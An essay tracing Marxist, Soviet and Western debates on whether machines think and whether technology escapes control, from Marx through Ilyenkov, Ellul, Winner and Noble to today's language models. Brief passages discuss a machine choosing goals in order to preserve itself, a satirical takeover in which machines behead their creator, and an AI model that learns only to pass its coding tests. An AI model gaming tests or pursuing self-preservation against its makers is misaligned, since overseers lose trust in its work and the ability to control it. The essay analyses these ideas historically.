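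His test is also unclear when applied to machines that do more than a loom. If imagining a structure means consciously picturing it, a machine would need some kind of experience to pass. If it means representing a result in advance and using that representation to choose the steps toward it, a chess program that compares future positions before it moves already does something similar. Marx had no reason to choose between these meanings, because no machine he discusses imagines a structure in either sense.

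### Instruments with a will of their own

Marx denies that machines create value, and he does not attribute thought or intentions to them. But his chapter on machinery is largely about their effects on workers' bodies, wages and hours. He describes capital as both having effects and pursuing a goal, but he attributes thought only to people. He never considers a machine that pursues a goal against its owner's wishes.

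Marx did know of other instruments that resisted their owners. He calls horsepower the worst of the motors handed down from earlier times, partly because "a horse has a head of his own", and praises James Watt's steam engine because its power was "entirely under man's control". In a note on slavery, he recalls that the ancients saw a slave as a tool that differed from animals and implements only in being able to speak. He adds that slaves mistreated animals and damaged tools to assert that they were men, so owners gave them only crude, heavy tools that were hard to break. In the factory, he writes, the automaton would run forever if not for "the weak bodies and the strong wills of its human attendants".

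For Marx, then, living instruments could be willful and machines could not. This generalization was sound for the machines of 1867, but nothing in his theory of value requires it. He counts domesticated animals among the instruments of labor and says their present form is the product of many generations of human labor. A plough horse therefore embodies past labor, and it is owned and can serve as capital. It creates no value on Marx's theory, but it can still be willful and refuse to pull.

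## Soviet Marxists on whether machines can think, 1953–1987

Soviet Marxists faced a question that Marx had not, whether a machine could think, because electronic computers reached them together with cybernetics, a theory that compared machines to living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948 and defined it as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system acts, senses the result and corrects its next action. Soviet writers had to reconcile cybernetics with dialectical materialism, the official state philosophy. According to dialectical materialism, mind is a product of matter, but matter has lower and higher forms, from the physical to the living and the social, and the laws of the lower forms do not explain the higher ones.

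Soviet Marxists at first rejected the idea that machines can think. *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (Kirtchik, 2023) describes how philosophy journals and the popular press denounced cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience" during the anti-American campaigns of Stalin's last years. In the best-known attack, "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?" (*Voprosy filosofii*, 1953), a writer using the pseudonym "Materialist" answered that it served capitalists who dreamed of factories without workers. The campaign did not affect the building of computers, which the state and the military badly wanted.

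Cybernetics was under attack in 1953, but in 1955 the same journal printed a defense of it by two mathematicians and a computer engineer, and the subject soon became respectable. The Academy of Sciences set up a council for it in 1959 under Aksel Berg, a radio engineer and admiral. The Kyiv publisher of Kopnin's *Theory of Knowledge and Cybernetics* (1964) credited cybernetics with helping people to subdue nature and accused idealists of exploiting it against dialectical materialism.

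### A machine that sets its own goals

Soviet philosophers still disagreed about whether a machine could think after cybernetics became respectable. In 1960 a Soviet philosophy journal printed an exchange on the question, and the US government translated the exchange the next year. M. N. Andryushchenko had written that a machine has "no aim, no needs, and no criteria". In *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*, Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in (1961) replied that nothing in dialectical materialism ruled out a thinking machine.

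They first dismissed the charge of idealism, since idealists put mind before matter and a thinking machine would be material. They answered the charge of mechanism, the reduction of thought to physics, with an analogy to the origin of life. They noted that dialectical materialists accept that life arose from lifeless matter as its organization grew more complex, and that a chemist who tries to create life is not reducing biology to chemistry. They asked why growing complexity should not also give a machine a new quality analogous to thought. They compared the belief that minds can arise only from life to the geocentrism that Engels had mocked. People were entering space, they argued, and philosophers should be ready to meet minds that did not arise from life.

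They defined having an aim as conceiving the result before acting, much as Marx had described the architect's advantage over the bee. They imagined a machine with artificial sense organs, a memory full of human knowledge and one general algorithm supplied by people. The machine would use these to construct several possible sets of instructions for itself, compare them by some general criterion and follow the best. They argued that choosing the instructions amounts to setting a goal, and following them amounts to pursuing it. Their example of a criterion was that the machine should preserve its own structure (the translation has "storage", evidently a slip).

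Three Soviet writers had already described a machine that works out its own goals and might choose them in order to survive. People supply the criterion from which the machine derives its goals, but they may not foresee those goals.

Andryushchenko answered that such a machine would have no needs. An engineer can "teach" a toy to go around an obstacle, but the toy feels no pain when it hits one, and the engineer could just as easily have made it strike the obstacle forever. An organism must exchange matter with its surroundings or die, so its reactions help it survive. A computer, by contrast, is safest switched off in an exhibition hall. Andryushchenko also argued that not every increase in quantity produces a new quality, and that a machine with more electronic tubes is still a physical device.

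Marx's bee also reappeared in the argument that similar results can have different causes. Bees build cells that give the most room for the least wax, a design problem that mathematicians solved only in the nineteenth century, yet nobody believes that bees think.

The warning about results is sound, but it concerns thought and feeling. On goals, Andryushchenko conceded that a self-organizing machine, by trying out variants partly by chance, can find one its designer did not foresee. We can infer much less about what the maker wanted from such a machine than from the toy, whose maker fixed every reaction in advance.

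### Kolmogorov's lecture and Dneprov's stadium

In a public lecture of 1961, "Automata and Life", the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov argued that people could in principle create life and thought artificially. He defined both by what they do, whatever they consist of. He held that a system with very many parts may acquire new properties even if each part does only arithmetic. But he did not think any existing machine had come close, and he blamed the belief that computers already imitated composers and poets on an extremely simplified idea of the human mind. As Kirtchik quotes him, he was a "big sceptic" in practice, but he thought it wrong "to hide behind the fact that there is no dialectic in the machine".

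The same year, the engineer and science fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov published a short story called "The Game". The organizer of a congress of young mathematicians gathers 1,400 of them in a stadium and gives each a simple rule for passing on a 0 or a 1. After playing for some hours, they learn that together they have translated a short Portuguese phrase into Russian. The organizer argues that since none of them knew what the group was doing, no one can talk seriously about thought in a machine whose parts cannot think. He concludes that even the subtlest imitation of thinking "is not thinking itself".

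Dneprov's story anticipates the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a man who follows written instructions to answer questions in Chinese, a language he does not understand. Mikhailov (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Think?*, grants that the man understands no Chinese but objects that we cannot infer from this whether the whole system does. A single neuron understands nothing either, yet we do not conclude that its owner understands nothing. The same objection applies to Dneprov's story, where the organizer concludes that the arrangement understands nothing because the players do not.

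His conclusion might still be true. A procedure that can translate only one short phrase is unlikely to involve understanding, however many people carry it out. The stadium does show that people can take part in intelligent work without grasping it. Babbage had admired the same thing in the French project whose human calculators only added and subtracted, and Marx had called such workers the "conscious linkages" of an automaton.

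In 1963 Berg and the philosopher Ernest Kolman published *Possible and Impossible in Cybernetics*, which included Kolmogorov's lecture. They stressed that people create computers and that computers work strictly by the rules of mathematics and logic. Kirtchik finds that cybernetics enthusiasts and orthodox philosophers largely converged on this view of computers as tools to think with, which could imitate and extend some human abilities but did not think. Soviet writers repeatedly made two arguments for it over the next quarter century.

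### The claim that machines only repeat

The first argument is that a computer can reproduce patterns people have given it but cannot create a new idea or image. Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general who became the chief organizer of Soviet AI research, made this argument in terms close to Marx's objectified labor. In 1985 he wrote that human knowledge and intellect take material form in a computer and that "the machine has no intellect of its own". He said that a chess tournament with a computer is really a tournament between programmers.

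Pospelov was right that programmers' work went into the chess program. A program may still beat the people who wrote it by finding moves they could not. Their skill explains how they were able to build such a program, but it does not follow that they had already thought of every move it played.

The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 is a harder test. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (tables of numbers) takes a number of steps that grows as *n* raised to some exponent. Decades of human work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A month earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026)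 had refuted two standard assumptions about how long certain computations must take. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman simplified and strengthened.

A machine that could only repeat what people had told it would have repeated that the exponent was probably 2. Nobody could have put these proofs into the models, because nobody had them. Like most human proofs, they may recombine known methods, but if that counts as repetition, few mathematicians have created anything.

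Andryushchenko claimed more narrowly that people formulate new problems, whereas a machine gathers only what is relevant to the problem it is given. The proofs refute the claim that machines cannot produce anything new, but they do not refute Andryushchenko's claim, because human mathematicians had posed both problems.

### Ilyenkov on thought as a social activity

According to the second argument, people think because countless generations have worked and talked together, and a brain's chemistry alone would not produce thought. The cultural theorist Yury Lotman, for example, advised in 1977 that a theory of AI should start from culture, which he called collective consciousness, rather than from the individual mind. The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov (1924–79) developed this argument furthest, and Alex Levant has since used it to criticize both the new materialists, who attribute agency to things,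 and the fear of AI.

Ilyenkov discovered Hegel as a student in Moscow before the army conscripted him in 1942. He fought in the battle for Berlin, and Filosofia's *Ilyenkov, Evald* mentions a photograph from that time of him visiting Hegel's grave. Moscow University later stopped him from teaching after he and a colleague argued that philosophers should study only thought.

"Machine and Man, Cybernetics and Philosophy" (1966), which Evald Ilyenkov wrote with Aleksandr Arsenyev and Vasily Davydov, argued that Western engineers and mathematicians had posed the problem wrongly by comparing a man with a machine. According to the paper, the real problem was "the relationship between man and man", which passes through the machines and other equipment of a civilization. Marx had reasoned in the same way about the weaver and the loom.

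This position depends on Ilyenkov's theory of the ideal. He modeled it on Marx's account of price, rather than on the ordinary sense of the word, in which ideal things exist only in the head. When a length of linen costs an ounce of gold, the gold stands for the value of the linen. *Reality of the Ideal* (Maidansky 2014) quotes his comment that value is "represented not in the head, but in gold". A diplomat represents a country, and a word represents a thing. In each case, one thing expresses the nature of another because of how people use it. Grammar, mathematics, law and morality are ideal in this sense. A child first meets them as facts of the surrounding world and has to make them her own.

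Ilyenkov held that the ideal exists only in human activity. Work fixes it in objects, and only a person who uses those objects in a human way can make it active again. A spoon, for example, embodies a way of eating that a baby banging it on the table has not yet learned.

Ilyenkov also described a "thinking body", an idea he found in Spinoza. Such a body thinks by moving along the contours of other bodies. A hand following the rim of a bowl, for example, moves in the shape of the bowl. A being that can do this with anything has no fixed repertoire of inborn movements. Maidansky cautions that Ilyenkov was developing this idea on Spinoza's behalf. The idea leaves out society, and Ilyenkov himself never regarded thought as a property of the body. He did hold that thinking beings act according to the nature of the things they deal with, and that they learn to do so through labor.

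Ilyenkov believed he could watch this happening at a school in Zagorsk, near Moscow, where the psychologist Aleksandr Meshcheryakov taught children who were both deaf and blind. The teachers began with practical needs such as eating. Rather than simply feed a child, they had her make part of the movement herself, so that she satisfied the need in the human way. One pupil, Alexander Suvorov, later earned a doctorate in psychology. When a student asked him how his mind could have developed without sight and hearing, he answered that "we see and hear by the eyes of all our friends". Chukhrov (2020), in *The philosophical disability of reason*, treats this as a model of Ilyenkov's view that a person thinks with the senses and brains of others as well as her own.

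The Zagorsk experiment is impressive evidence that thought needs upbringing. It is weaker evidence about the role of the brain, because every child at the school had a human one, and so it could not show what the same upbringing would do for something without a human brain.

Ilyenkov's last point was that a computer can only solve or neutralize a contradiction, which formal logic treats as an error to remove. A thinking person, he argued, stays with the contradiction until it leads to something new. His great example of such reasoning was *Capital*. Marx found that profit could not arise from the exchange of equal values, but could not arise without exchange either. He found its source outside exchange, in the unpaid part of the worker's day.

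Ilyenkov therefore concluded that building an artificial mind would require modeling the whole of culture, not just a brain. Chukhrov states the condition more strictly, saying it would require an entire machine civilization completely independent of the human one.

### The Black Box and the state

In Ilyenkov's satire "The Mystery of the Black Box" (1968), a cybernetician named Adam Adamich decides that human thought is essentially the same as computation and builds machines that improve themselves. One of them, the Thinking Ear, eventually hears every sound on the planet. Space is silent, so it has nothing more to hear, but its program still requires it to improve. To deal with such contradictions, the machines set up a Black Box, into which excess data disappear. They convict Adam Adamich of excessive thinking, cut off his head and replace it with a memory device.

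Ilyenkov meant this story as an attack on people who mistake calculation for thought. His machines never think in his sense, but they still take over. The Ear keeps following its instruction to improve after the instruction no longer serves a purpose, and the machines remove the man who gave it. The plot does not require them to be conscious or to share in human culture. Accepting Ilyenkov's whole theory of thought is therefore not in itself a reason to dismiss the danger Christiano describes, since a takeover in Christiano's sense requires only goals and effects.

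The story was also about the Soviet Union. Kirtchik notes that its supreme machine is called "Control System". At the time, the Ukrainian cybernetician Viktor Glushkov was promoting a nationwide computer network to manage the economy. Ilyenkov accepted computers as an aid to thought, but he feared officials would come to treat people as quantities to manage.

In archival papers from the 1960s that Maidansky (2024) studied, Ilyenkov calls the state "the most malignant and inhuman" of all the machines people have made. He saw Soviet socialism as an ugly version of the dream of a "machine smarter than man". The comparison fits his theory because a state consists of people and their work, but an official who applies a rule, like a player in Dneprov's stadium, may neither know nor decide what the whole is doing. Citizens then face their own collective power as something alien. Marx had said this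 of capital, and Ilyenkov applied it to a country that had abolished private capital.

### Ilyenkov's opponents

David Dubrovsky, then a little-known philosopher, attacked Ilyenkov in 1968. He argued that when someone sees a tree, the tree sets off a pattern of activity in the nervous system, and the person experiences that pattern as an image. The image is ideal, in the sense of being a subjective reality, but it is also information that the brain carries. Dubrovsky expected cybernetics to decipher the brain's code one day and simulate thought.

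Ilyenkov answered in *Voprosy filosofii* three months later. He agreed that the brain carries out every mental function. But he argued that animals' behavior depended less and less on inherited nerve structures as they evolved, and that this dependence disappears in humans, who inherit their higher abilities through the objects and customs of their culture. Maidansky, who sides with him, remarks that it would seem foolish to look for the neural code of a price.

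That remark is fair about prices, but Dubrovsky was asking where an individual does the thinking, whereas Ilyenkov explains where the content of thought comes from. A stroke can leave a merchant unable to work out a price even though the market carries on as before, so something necessary to her thinking was in her head. Dubrovsky's question matters more for machines than Ilyenkov allowed, because if thinking is a way of processing information, something other than a brain might do it, wherever the content came from.

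In *Informatics, Cybernetics, Intellect* (1979), Veniamin Pushkin and Arkady Ursul defended cybernetics more ambitiously, from within Marxism. Chukhrov, who also sides with Ilyenkov, finds an answer to each of their three arguments in Ilyenkov's writings.

The argument that machines can be dialectical starts from self-regulation. Blood circulation regulates itself, and so do machines that learn. If development is what makes a process dialectical, then self-developing machines are dialectical too. Ilyenkov answers that a dialectical process involves something outside itself, which changes it, whereas a self-regulating system only maintains itself. This is convincing for a thermostat, but less so for a machine that revises its plans in response to unexpected events.

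Pushkin and Ursul point out that, for a Marxist, material processes and social surroundings determine consciousness. If the individual is part of the social system, that system should be able to model consciousness as its product. Ilyenkov objects that they still treat consciousness as something the brain has evolved, with society as an extension. Even if he is right, their inference still holds, because a theory on which society makes minds out of creatures that cannot yet think should leave open what else society might make minds from.

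Their third argument concerns the difference between reason, which finds new ways of understanding, and mere rule-following. They regard the rules as earlier reason that people have formalized. Long division was once an achievement and is now a routine, but they argue that it still counts as thought even though it has become easy to teach. Ilyenkov replies that reasoning changes in kind when it becomes a rule, or what Marx would call dead labor, and cannot automatically turn back into thought.

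That is a good description of a pocket calculator, but it can be used to evade the question. If a task stops counting as thought because a machine can do it, no machine could ever count as thinking, and we would learn nothing from the fact that none does. The description also doesn't fit the proofs of 2026, since no one had reduced the search for them to a rule that the models could follow.

### The AI council

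While the philosophers argued, engineers built a research program on the view that computers are tools. The Academy set up its first scientific council on AI in 1973, headed by Germogen Pospelov. His namesake Dmitry Pospelov led the research. He criticized American programs that searched for a path through a maze of options known in advance, because people solving real problems must often work out what the options are. He wanted to give machines a model of their surroundings in something like ordinary language, with values such as "very far" and "closer than". Managers could then use the machines to help run a seaport or a city, which no set of equations describes completely.

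This research program classified machines by how they worked. The Soviet chess program Kaissa had become world champion, but its members denied that it was AI because it searched through combinations of moves instead of imitating a human player. The grandmaster Mikhail Botvinnik spent decades on a program that would reason as a master does, but it never played competitively. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who later became famous for their theory of how machines learn from data, did not belong to the AI councils, although today's language models have more in common with their work than with Botvinnik's.

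In 1986 Germogen Pospelov told the Academy that AI "in the literal sense of the word does not exist and will not exist", while asking it to create a new AI council. He estimated that about 250 people worked in the field in the Soviet Union and probably several thousand in the United States, and he argued that the Soviet Union would fall further behind without a council. The Academy established it in 1987.

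Pospelov saw no inconsistency, because he used "AI" to mean the ability of computers to produce the results that human creative work produces. Yet the program also aimed to build machines that would take over when a problem became too complex for people. Kirtchik asks in her subtitle whether a machine that cannot think can control. The Soviet engineers denied that machines could think but hoped they could control, so their confidence that the computer was only a tool gave them no reason to withhold control from it.

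### A model trained on written culture

Ilyenkov's condition looked impossible to meet in 1966, when computers held little more than the data for the task at hand. A language model has learned grammar, arithmetic and the forms of argument from a large part of what people have written. Ilyenkov counted these as ideal, and in his theory a child acquires them from the same source.

Mikhailov, who works at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, concludes that language models do understand in a functional sense. He argues that brains and models both keep refining their picture of things by reducing their prediction errors. He also sees four large differences between them. The brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a model needs. It corrects itself locally and continuously, whereas training adjusts a model's whole network at once. A person knows an apple by its taste and weight, while a model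 represents the word "apple" by its relations to other words. A person's memories keep changing her brain, but a model's weights stay fixed while people use it.

The third difference makes Ilyenkov's theory relevant again. Written culture is only part of culture, and on his account it is the hardened part. Training a model on cookbooks gives it no experience of using a spoon. Mikhailov attributes models' confident false statements to their lack of any check against reality, but he allows that an agent has such a check because it acts and gets results back. A coding agent, for example, runs its program and revises the code if the program fails. It is using human tools for a human purpose, though its environment is much narrower than a child's kitchen.

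No model comes near to creating a machine civilization independent of the human one, but no person could create a civilization independently of human culture either. Suvorov, a deafblind pupil at Zagorsk, relied on what his friends saw, and Ilyenkov treated that dependence as the source of Suvorov's mind. If a pupil who borrows from human culture can still think, such borrowing is not enough by itself to show that a model cannot.

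Ivashchuk (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as a perennial issue in philosophy*, uses Zagorsk to reach the opposite conclusion. She points out that models decline when trained on the output of similar models (model autophagy disorder), and takes this as a sign that AI is secondary to human thought and cannot get beyond itself. But an untaught child would also fare badly, so the decline shows that models depend on others, not that they cannot think.

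Ivashchuk's main argument is that thinking develops through resolving a contradiction. The child at Zagorsk can keep satisfying her needs only by giving up their direct satisfaction, and she becomes a thinking person by finding a way to live with others that resolves this. A neural network has no life at stake, Ivashchuk argues, so it cannot face such a contradiction and cannot think in the strict sense. She rejects the more common objection that models lack bodies, because every network has a material basis.

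Ivashchuk's argument is close to Andryushchenko's 1960 argument about the computer that is safest when switched off. It may be correct about thinking, but it departs from the claim that thought is social. A model can take in culture and work with people, but on this argument it cannot think because it is not alive. Borshchev and his colleagues had already asked why life should be the only possible basis for thought, and Ivashchuk, like Andryushchenko, answers by pointing to needs. A machine without needs might still pursue a goal, as the Thinking Ear does.

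The older view of the computer as a tool also survives in Russia. Koryakin (2025), in *The Problem of the Essence of Computer Technology*, calls computers a universal means of human self-development. Ivashchuk is less hopeful. She describes AI as a collective product that its makers design for one person or group to appropriate, like the machinery of a state or an army, and she thinks it could help a few people monopolize social power. Meshcheryakov's teachers used their great power over their pupils to make them independent, but she writes that the experiment did not show how to stop the stronger side from keeping that power for itself.

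## Ellul and Winner on technology out of control, 1954–1986

Ilyenkov feared a state that ran like a machine, with officials applying rules none of them had chosen. Western critics of industrial society meanwhile made a similar complaint about technology in general. They argued that it develops by its own logic and escapes human direction, a thesis called autonomous technology. Several had learned from Marx, and their books are the closest thing the left has to a precedent for the fear of losing control of AI.

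Jacques Ellul (1912–94), a law professor in Bordeaux and a lay theologian, gave the thesis its best-known form in *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1954). The book is about what he called technique, "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. Machines are only part of it. An office filing system, a propaganda campaign and a training program for athletes are also technique, because in each case someone has studied an activity, looked for the one best way to do it and replaced custom or personal judgment with that method.

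### How technique grows

Ellul thought that once people have measured the results of two methods, they no longer have a real choice between them, just as nobody decides that 4 is greater than 3. A manager who compares two processes and adopts the more productive one does only what a machine could do, and Ellul called him "a device for recording effects and results". People may prefer a less efficient method on moral grounds, but Ellul thought they would lose to competitors who used the more efficient one. For example, he thought a country under attack by propaganda could reply effectively only with propaganda.

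He also thought that technique grows without anyone planning it, which he called self-augmentation. He stated two laws: technical progress is irreversible within a civilization, and it tends to be geometric, because new techniques combine with existing ones. Counting only pairs, ten techniques allow 45 combinations and twenty allow 190. New techniques also cause problems that only further techniques can solve. For example, garbage-disposal units in household sinks pollute rivers with waste that bacteria can break down only with a great deal of oxygen, so engineers must then find a way to oxygenate the rivers.

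Ellul often writes as though technique were alive, calling it a blind force that sees more clearly than the best human minds. But his explanation requires only many technicians who each improve some detail, and competition that puts anyone who refuses the improvements at a disadvantage. The sociologist Robert Merton stressed in his foreword to the American edition that, on Ellul's account, "no one wills it". Ellul denied being a fatalist. He said he was describing a probable course of events, which people might change if enough of them saw the threat and resisted.

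Ellul's comparison with 3 and 4 is the weak point because it works only when there is a single quantity to measure. Two ways of making a part may differ in speed, cost, accuracy, safety and the skill they demand. Ellul mentions firms that gave up high output for steadier production and says they were still only improving the method, but someone had to decide that steadiness mattered more than output.

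### Ellul's debt to Marx and his break with him

Ellul read *Capital* at eighteen, when his father was out of work, and thought it explained what was happening to his family. *Ellul and Marx* (Van Vleet, 2018) shows how much Ellul kept from it, including the idea that modern people are alienated from their work, from one another and from themselves. But he blamed this alienation mainly on technique rather than capitalism.

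Ellul explained the change in interviews for Canadian radio, which appear in *Perspectives on Our Age* (Ellul, 2004). In the 1930s he and his friend Bernard Charbonneau noticed that a Soviet factory and an American factory were much the same. Whatever explained modern society had to be something the two countries shared, so he concluded that technique could now play "the part that capital had played" in Marx's explanation of the nineteenth century. He still admired Marx but thought him a victim of his century's faith in progress and work. He also thought Marx had reconciled workers to machinery, and so helped to end popular resistance to technique, by teaching them that their masters had enslaved them and that machines could free them.

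Ellul expected technique to dominate society under socialism too. He thought a planned economy could produce results faster than a market, but that a plan would fail without penalties that only a state could impose on people who ignored it. Countries competing with the Soviet Union would have to copy its methods, so planning would spread. He argued that in such a world the important question is who can absorb technical progress fastest, and it hardly matters who owns the factories.

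The Soviet comparison is a serious problem for the view that private ownership alone makes machinery oppressive. A Marxist can reply that the Soviet Union was under capitalist pressure from outside, because it had to keep up with capitalist armies. That is plausible, but it makes rivalry between states the cause, and two states that had both abolished private capital could still be rivals.

Ellul's forecasts were less successful. He expected technique to destroy capitalism, but Soviet planning collapsed instead. His own evidence also counts against his view that technical choice is automatic and people merely record the results, since it shows that owners could suppress an efficient machine when it threatened their profits. He reports that capitalist firms bought patents to leave them unused, and that a buyer destroyed the machinery of England's largest glass factory in 1933. He even says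 that the bourgeoisie adopted technique only because it made them money.

### Winner's mechanisms

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, was at Berkeley in December 1964 when a speaker urged students to put their bodies on the gears of "the machine", meaning the university and the institutions around it. His *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) took up Ellul's subject without relying on laws of progress. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he asked "What governs?" rather than "Who governs?", meaning whether some conditions govern an advanced society regardless of who holds office.

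One of his answers is technological drift, in which many separate innovations interact to produce results nobody chose. His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s they replaced their dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles, which let them round up the whole herd in one operation. They no longer spent the winter close to the animals, so tame reindeer went wild. Fewer calves were born, possibly because the roundups exhausted pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, so they sold their stock and gave up herding. A highly egalitarian community became unequal almost overnight. The herders had sensibly chosen a faster vehicle, but Winner writes that they "never knew what hit them" when the wider effects followed.

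Drift also causes trouble for democratic politics, which relies on people organizing to defend their interests. The families who lost their herds could not have organized against the snowmobile beforehand, because they did not know it would harm them.

Such changes are hard to undo because of what Winner calls the technological imperative. A car is of little use without roads, fuel and traffic control, and these need industries and administrations. The Society Pages quotes his remark that a technology requires "the entire set of means to the means". Once people depend on the car, they must maintain these systems too, whether or not they would have voted for them.

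Winner describes reverse adaptation, in which people change their goals to suit the means they have. Mars Hill Audio's introduction to an excerpt from his book traces the idea to Ellul and Merton. A school might adopt a standardized test to check whether pupils are learning, then gradually come to define learning as whatever the test measures. When an AI model learns only to pass its coding tests, its developers still want working software, but the school has forgotten its original goal. Winner was thinking mainly of large organizations, which may look for a new mission to suit their equipment when their old mission ends.

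In his last chapter, Winner reads Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as a story about abandoned responsibility, though films have made it one about a monster. Victor Frankenstein builds a living creature, runs away in horror when it opens its eyes, and tries to forget it. The creature learns to speak, seeks company, and turns to murder after people reject it. Winner argues that Frankenstein's fault was releasing his work into the world without caring for it or thinking about its place there.

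This is a good reading of the novel, and it fits companies that release a system before they understand it. But it gives little weight to the creature's desires. The creature demands a mate and takes revenge when Frankenstein refuses. The plot depends on the creature's own goals as well as Frankenstein's responsibility, so blaming Frankenstein gives us no reason to deny that his creature has a will.

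Elsewhere Winner does deny that machines come to life. He discusses E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people live underground and depend on a Machine for everything until they can no longer control it. Winner says the strange life in such machines is "human life transferred into artifice", and that vulgar science fiction films are mistaken in showing it arise spontaneously.

Winner counts Marx among the theorists of autonomous technology. He argues that Marx's "mechanical monster" is more than rhetoric because it follows from the theory of alienated labor that Marx worked out in 1844. In that theory, workers put their lives into what they make, and the product then confronts them as a hostile power. This reading captures how the factory felt to the people in it, but it leaves out much of Marx's later explanation, in which the hostile power is capital.

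### Bridges with politics

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) disputes the view that only the social or economic system around a technology matters. Winner granted that this view had "an obvious wisdom", since it makes people look at who designs and uses a device, but objected that it can also keep them from looking at the device itself. He reprinted the essay in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986).

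The essay's famous example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York, which Winner took from Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, the official who built them. According to Caro, Moses kept the bridges too low for buses, which kept poor and Black people, who relied on buses, away from his park at Jones Beach. The bridges would continue to exclude them long after Moses had lost office.

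The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed this story in 1999, pointing out that the rules already barred buses from parkways, that low bridges were common on such roads and that other routes led to the beach. The historian Thomas Campanella later measured the bridges on one of Moses's parkways and found them lower than those on comparable roads, which gives Caro's account some support. Moses's motive remains uncertain. Winner's general point still holds, because rebuilding a bridge takes much longer than repealing a ban on buses.

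A less famous example of his bears more directly on Marxism. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago installed molding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled men they replaced. Those men had organized the local union, and the company abandoned the machines once the union was broken.

Winner also considered technologies that might require a particular kind of authority regardless of who owns them. He could cite Friedrich Engels, who argued in the 1870s that a cotton mill's machinery would impose fixed hours and discipline on its workers even after a revolution. Engels thus accepted, long before Ellul wrote, that changing the owner would not remove all of the machine's power over the worker.

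### The Marxist reply

Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher, agreed with Ellul that technology is not neutral. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he argued that it had become a form of social control, which people accepted because it made their lives comfortable. But he traced this control to the interests that shape a society's technology, and he thought a free society could develop different science and machines, though he said little about how anyone would design them.

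Harry Braverman, who had worked as a coppersmith, gave a more concrete account in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He started from Marx's architect, who imagines a structure before building it. He argued that managers in a modern firm take over the planning and leave workers only the execution, which makes workers cheaper and easier to control. Braverman thought that new machinery could often reunite planning and execution, but that owners use it to keep them separate. He wrote that blaming machines for power that comes from social relations was fetishism in Marx's sense.

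The historian David Noble tested this argument in detail in *Forces of Production* (1984), a study of the machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, that cut metal parts. In the 1940s a skilled machinist read the drawing, set up the machine and guided the cut. Manufacturers had automated long runs of identical parts, but they made most parts in small batches, and to automate those they needed a machine that could switch between jobs.

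One solution was record-playback, which General Electric developed in Schenectady, New York, in 1946–47. A machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the machine's movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them from the tape. The tape was almost literally objectified labor. Kurt Vonnegut, who worked in publicity for the company there, imagined the result in his novel *Player Piano* (1952), where a machinist is proud that engineers chose to record his movements and then loses his job because the tape replaces him.

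The other solution was numerical control. A programmer in an office described the part mathematically and converted the description into commands for the cutting tool, so no machinist had to make the part first. Starting in 1949, the Air Force paid engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop it. According to notes on Noble's earlier essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the engineers assumed the programming would be trivial because they did not realize how much unwritten knowledge machinists had. The military spent $62 million on development alone. The early machines performed poorly and were too expensive for small firms.

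Noble argues that numerical control was never fairly compared with record-playback. If technical choice were automatic, numerical control would have had to win such a comparison. The Air Force created a market for it by buying machines for its contractors, and managers liked it because it gave the office control of the work. With record-playback, they still depended on the machinist for each new part, and he could influence how fast the machine ran. General Electric's managers remembered the risk of depending on skilled workers, because the company had been through a national strike in 1946.

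Numerical control did have one technical advantage. Aircraft makers needed parts with complicated curves that a machinist could hardly cut accurately enough to record. This explains why the Air Force wanted it, but not why industry neglected the cheaper method for the simpler parts that most shops made, which is where Noble's case is strongest.

Even in large plants, the office did not gain complete control. The machines still needed someone who could tell when a cut was going wrong, and operators with no authority had little reason to step in. General Electric later let some operators in Lynn, Massachusetts, organize this work themselves. According to Noble, the experiment ended because managers feared for their authority.

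Some readers thought Noble had generalized too far. In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and Fallows disputed the idea that automation takes away workers' skills. Kuttner, who ran a tool company in Michigan, wrote that aerospace plants like those Noble studied had fewer than 10% of the numerically controlled machines in use. In small shops, he said, the new tools had turned workers "from bee to architect". Fallows admired the history but rejected the suggestion that automation almost inevitably oppresses people. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* found that between 1970 and 2010 industries more exposed to these tools raised their productivity and cut production jobs, but that union members were shielded from the losses.

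Kuttner's objection weakens Braverman's expectation that capital will keep planning and execution apart. But it supports Noble's central argument, because if one kind of machine can either remove skill or add to it, the machine does not determine the outcome. The finding about unions also supports that argument. When someone calls a design inevitable, Noble's history is therefore a good reason to ask which alternatives were funded. It doesn't show that a firm or a state could have refused to automate at all while its rivals went ahead.

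### Losing control of AI without a rogue machine

Recent writers on AI have used these ideas mostly to criticize particular products. *Totalitarian Technics* (2025) applies the ideas of Ellul and the American historian Lewis Mumford to AI scribes, programs that write up a doctor's notes. Ellul saw only technique reinforcing itself, whereas Mumford believed people could still redirect technology toward life. If a doctor starts to phrase her questions so that the program can record the answers, she has changed her practice to suit the tool, as Winner would have predicted.

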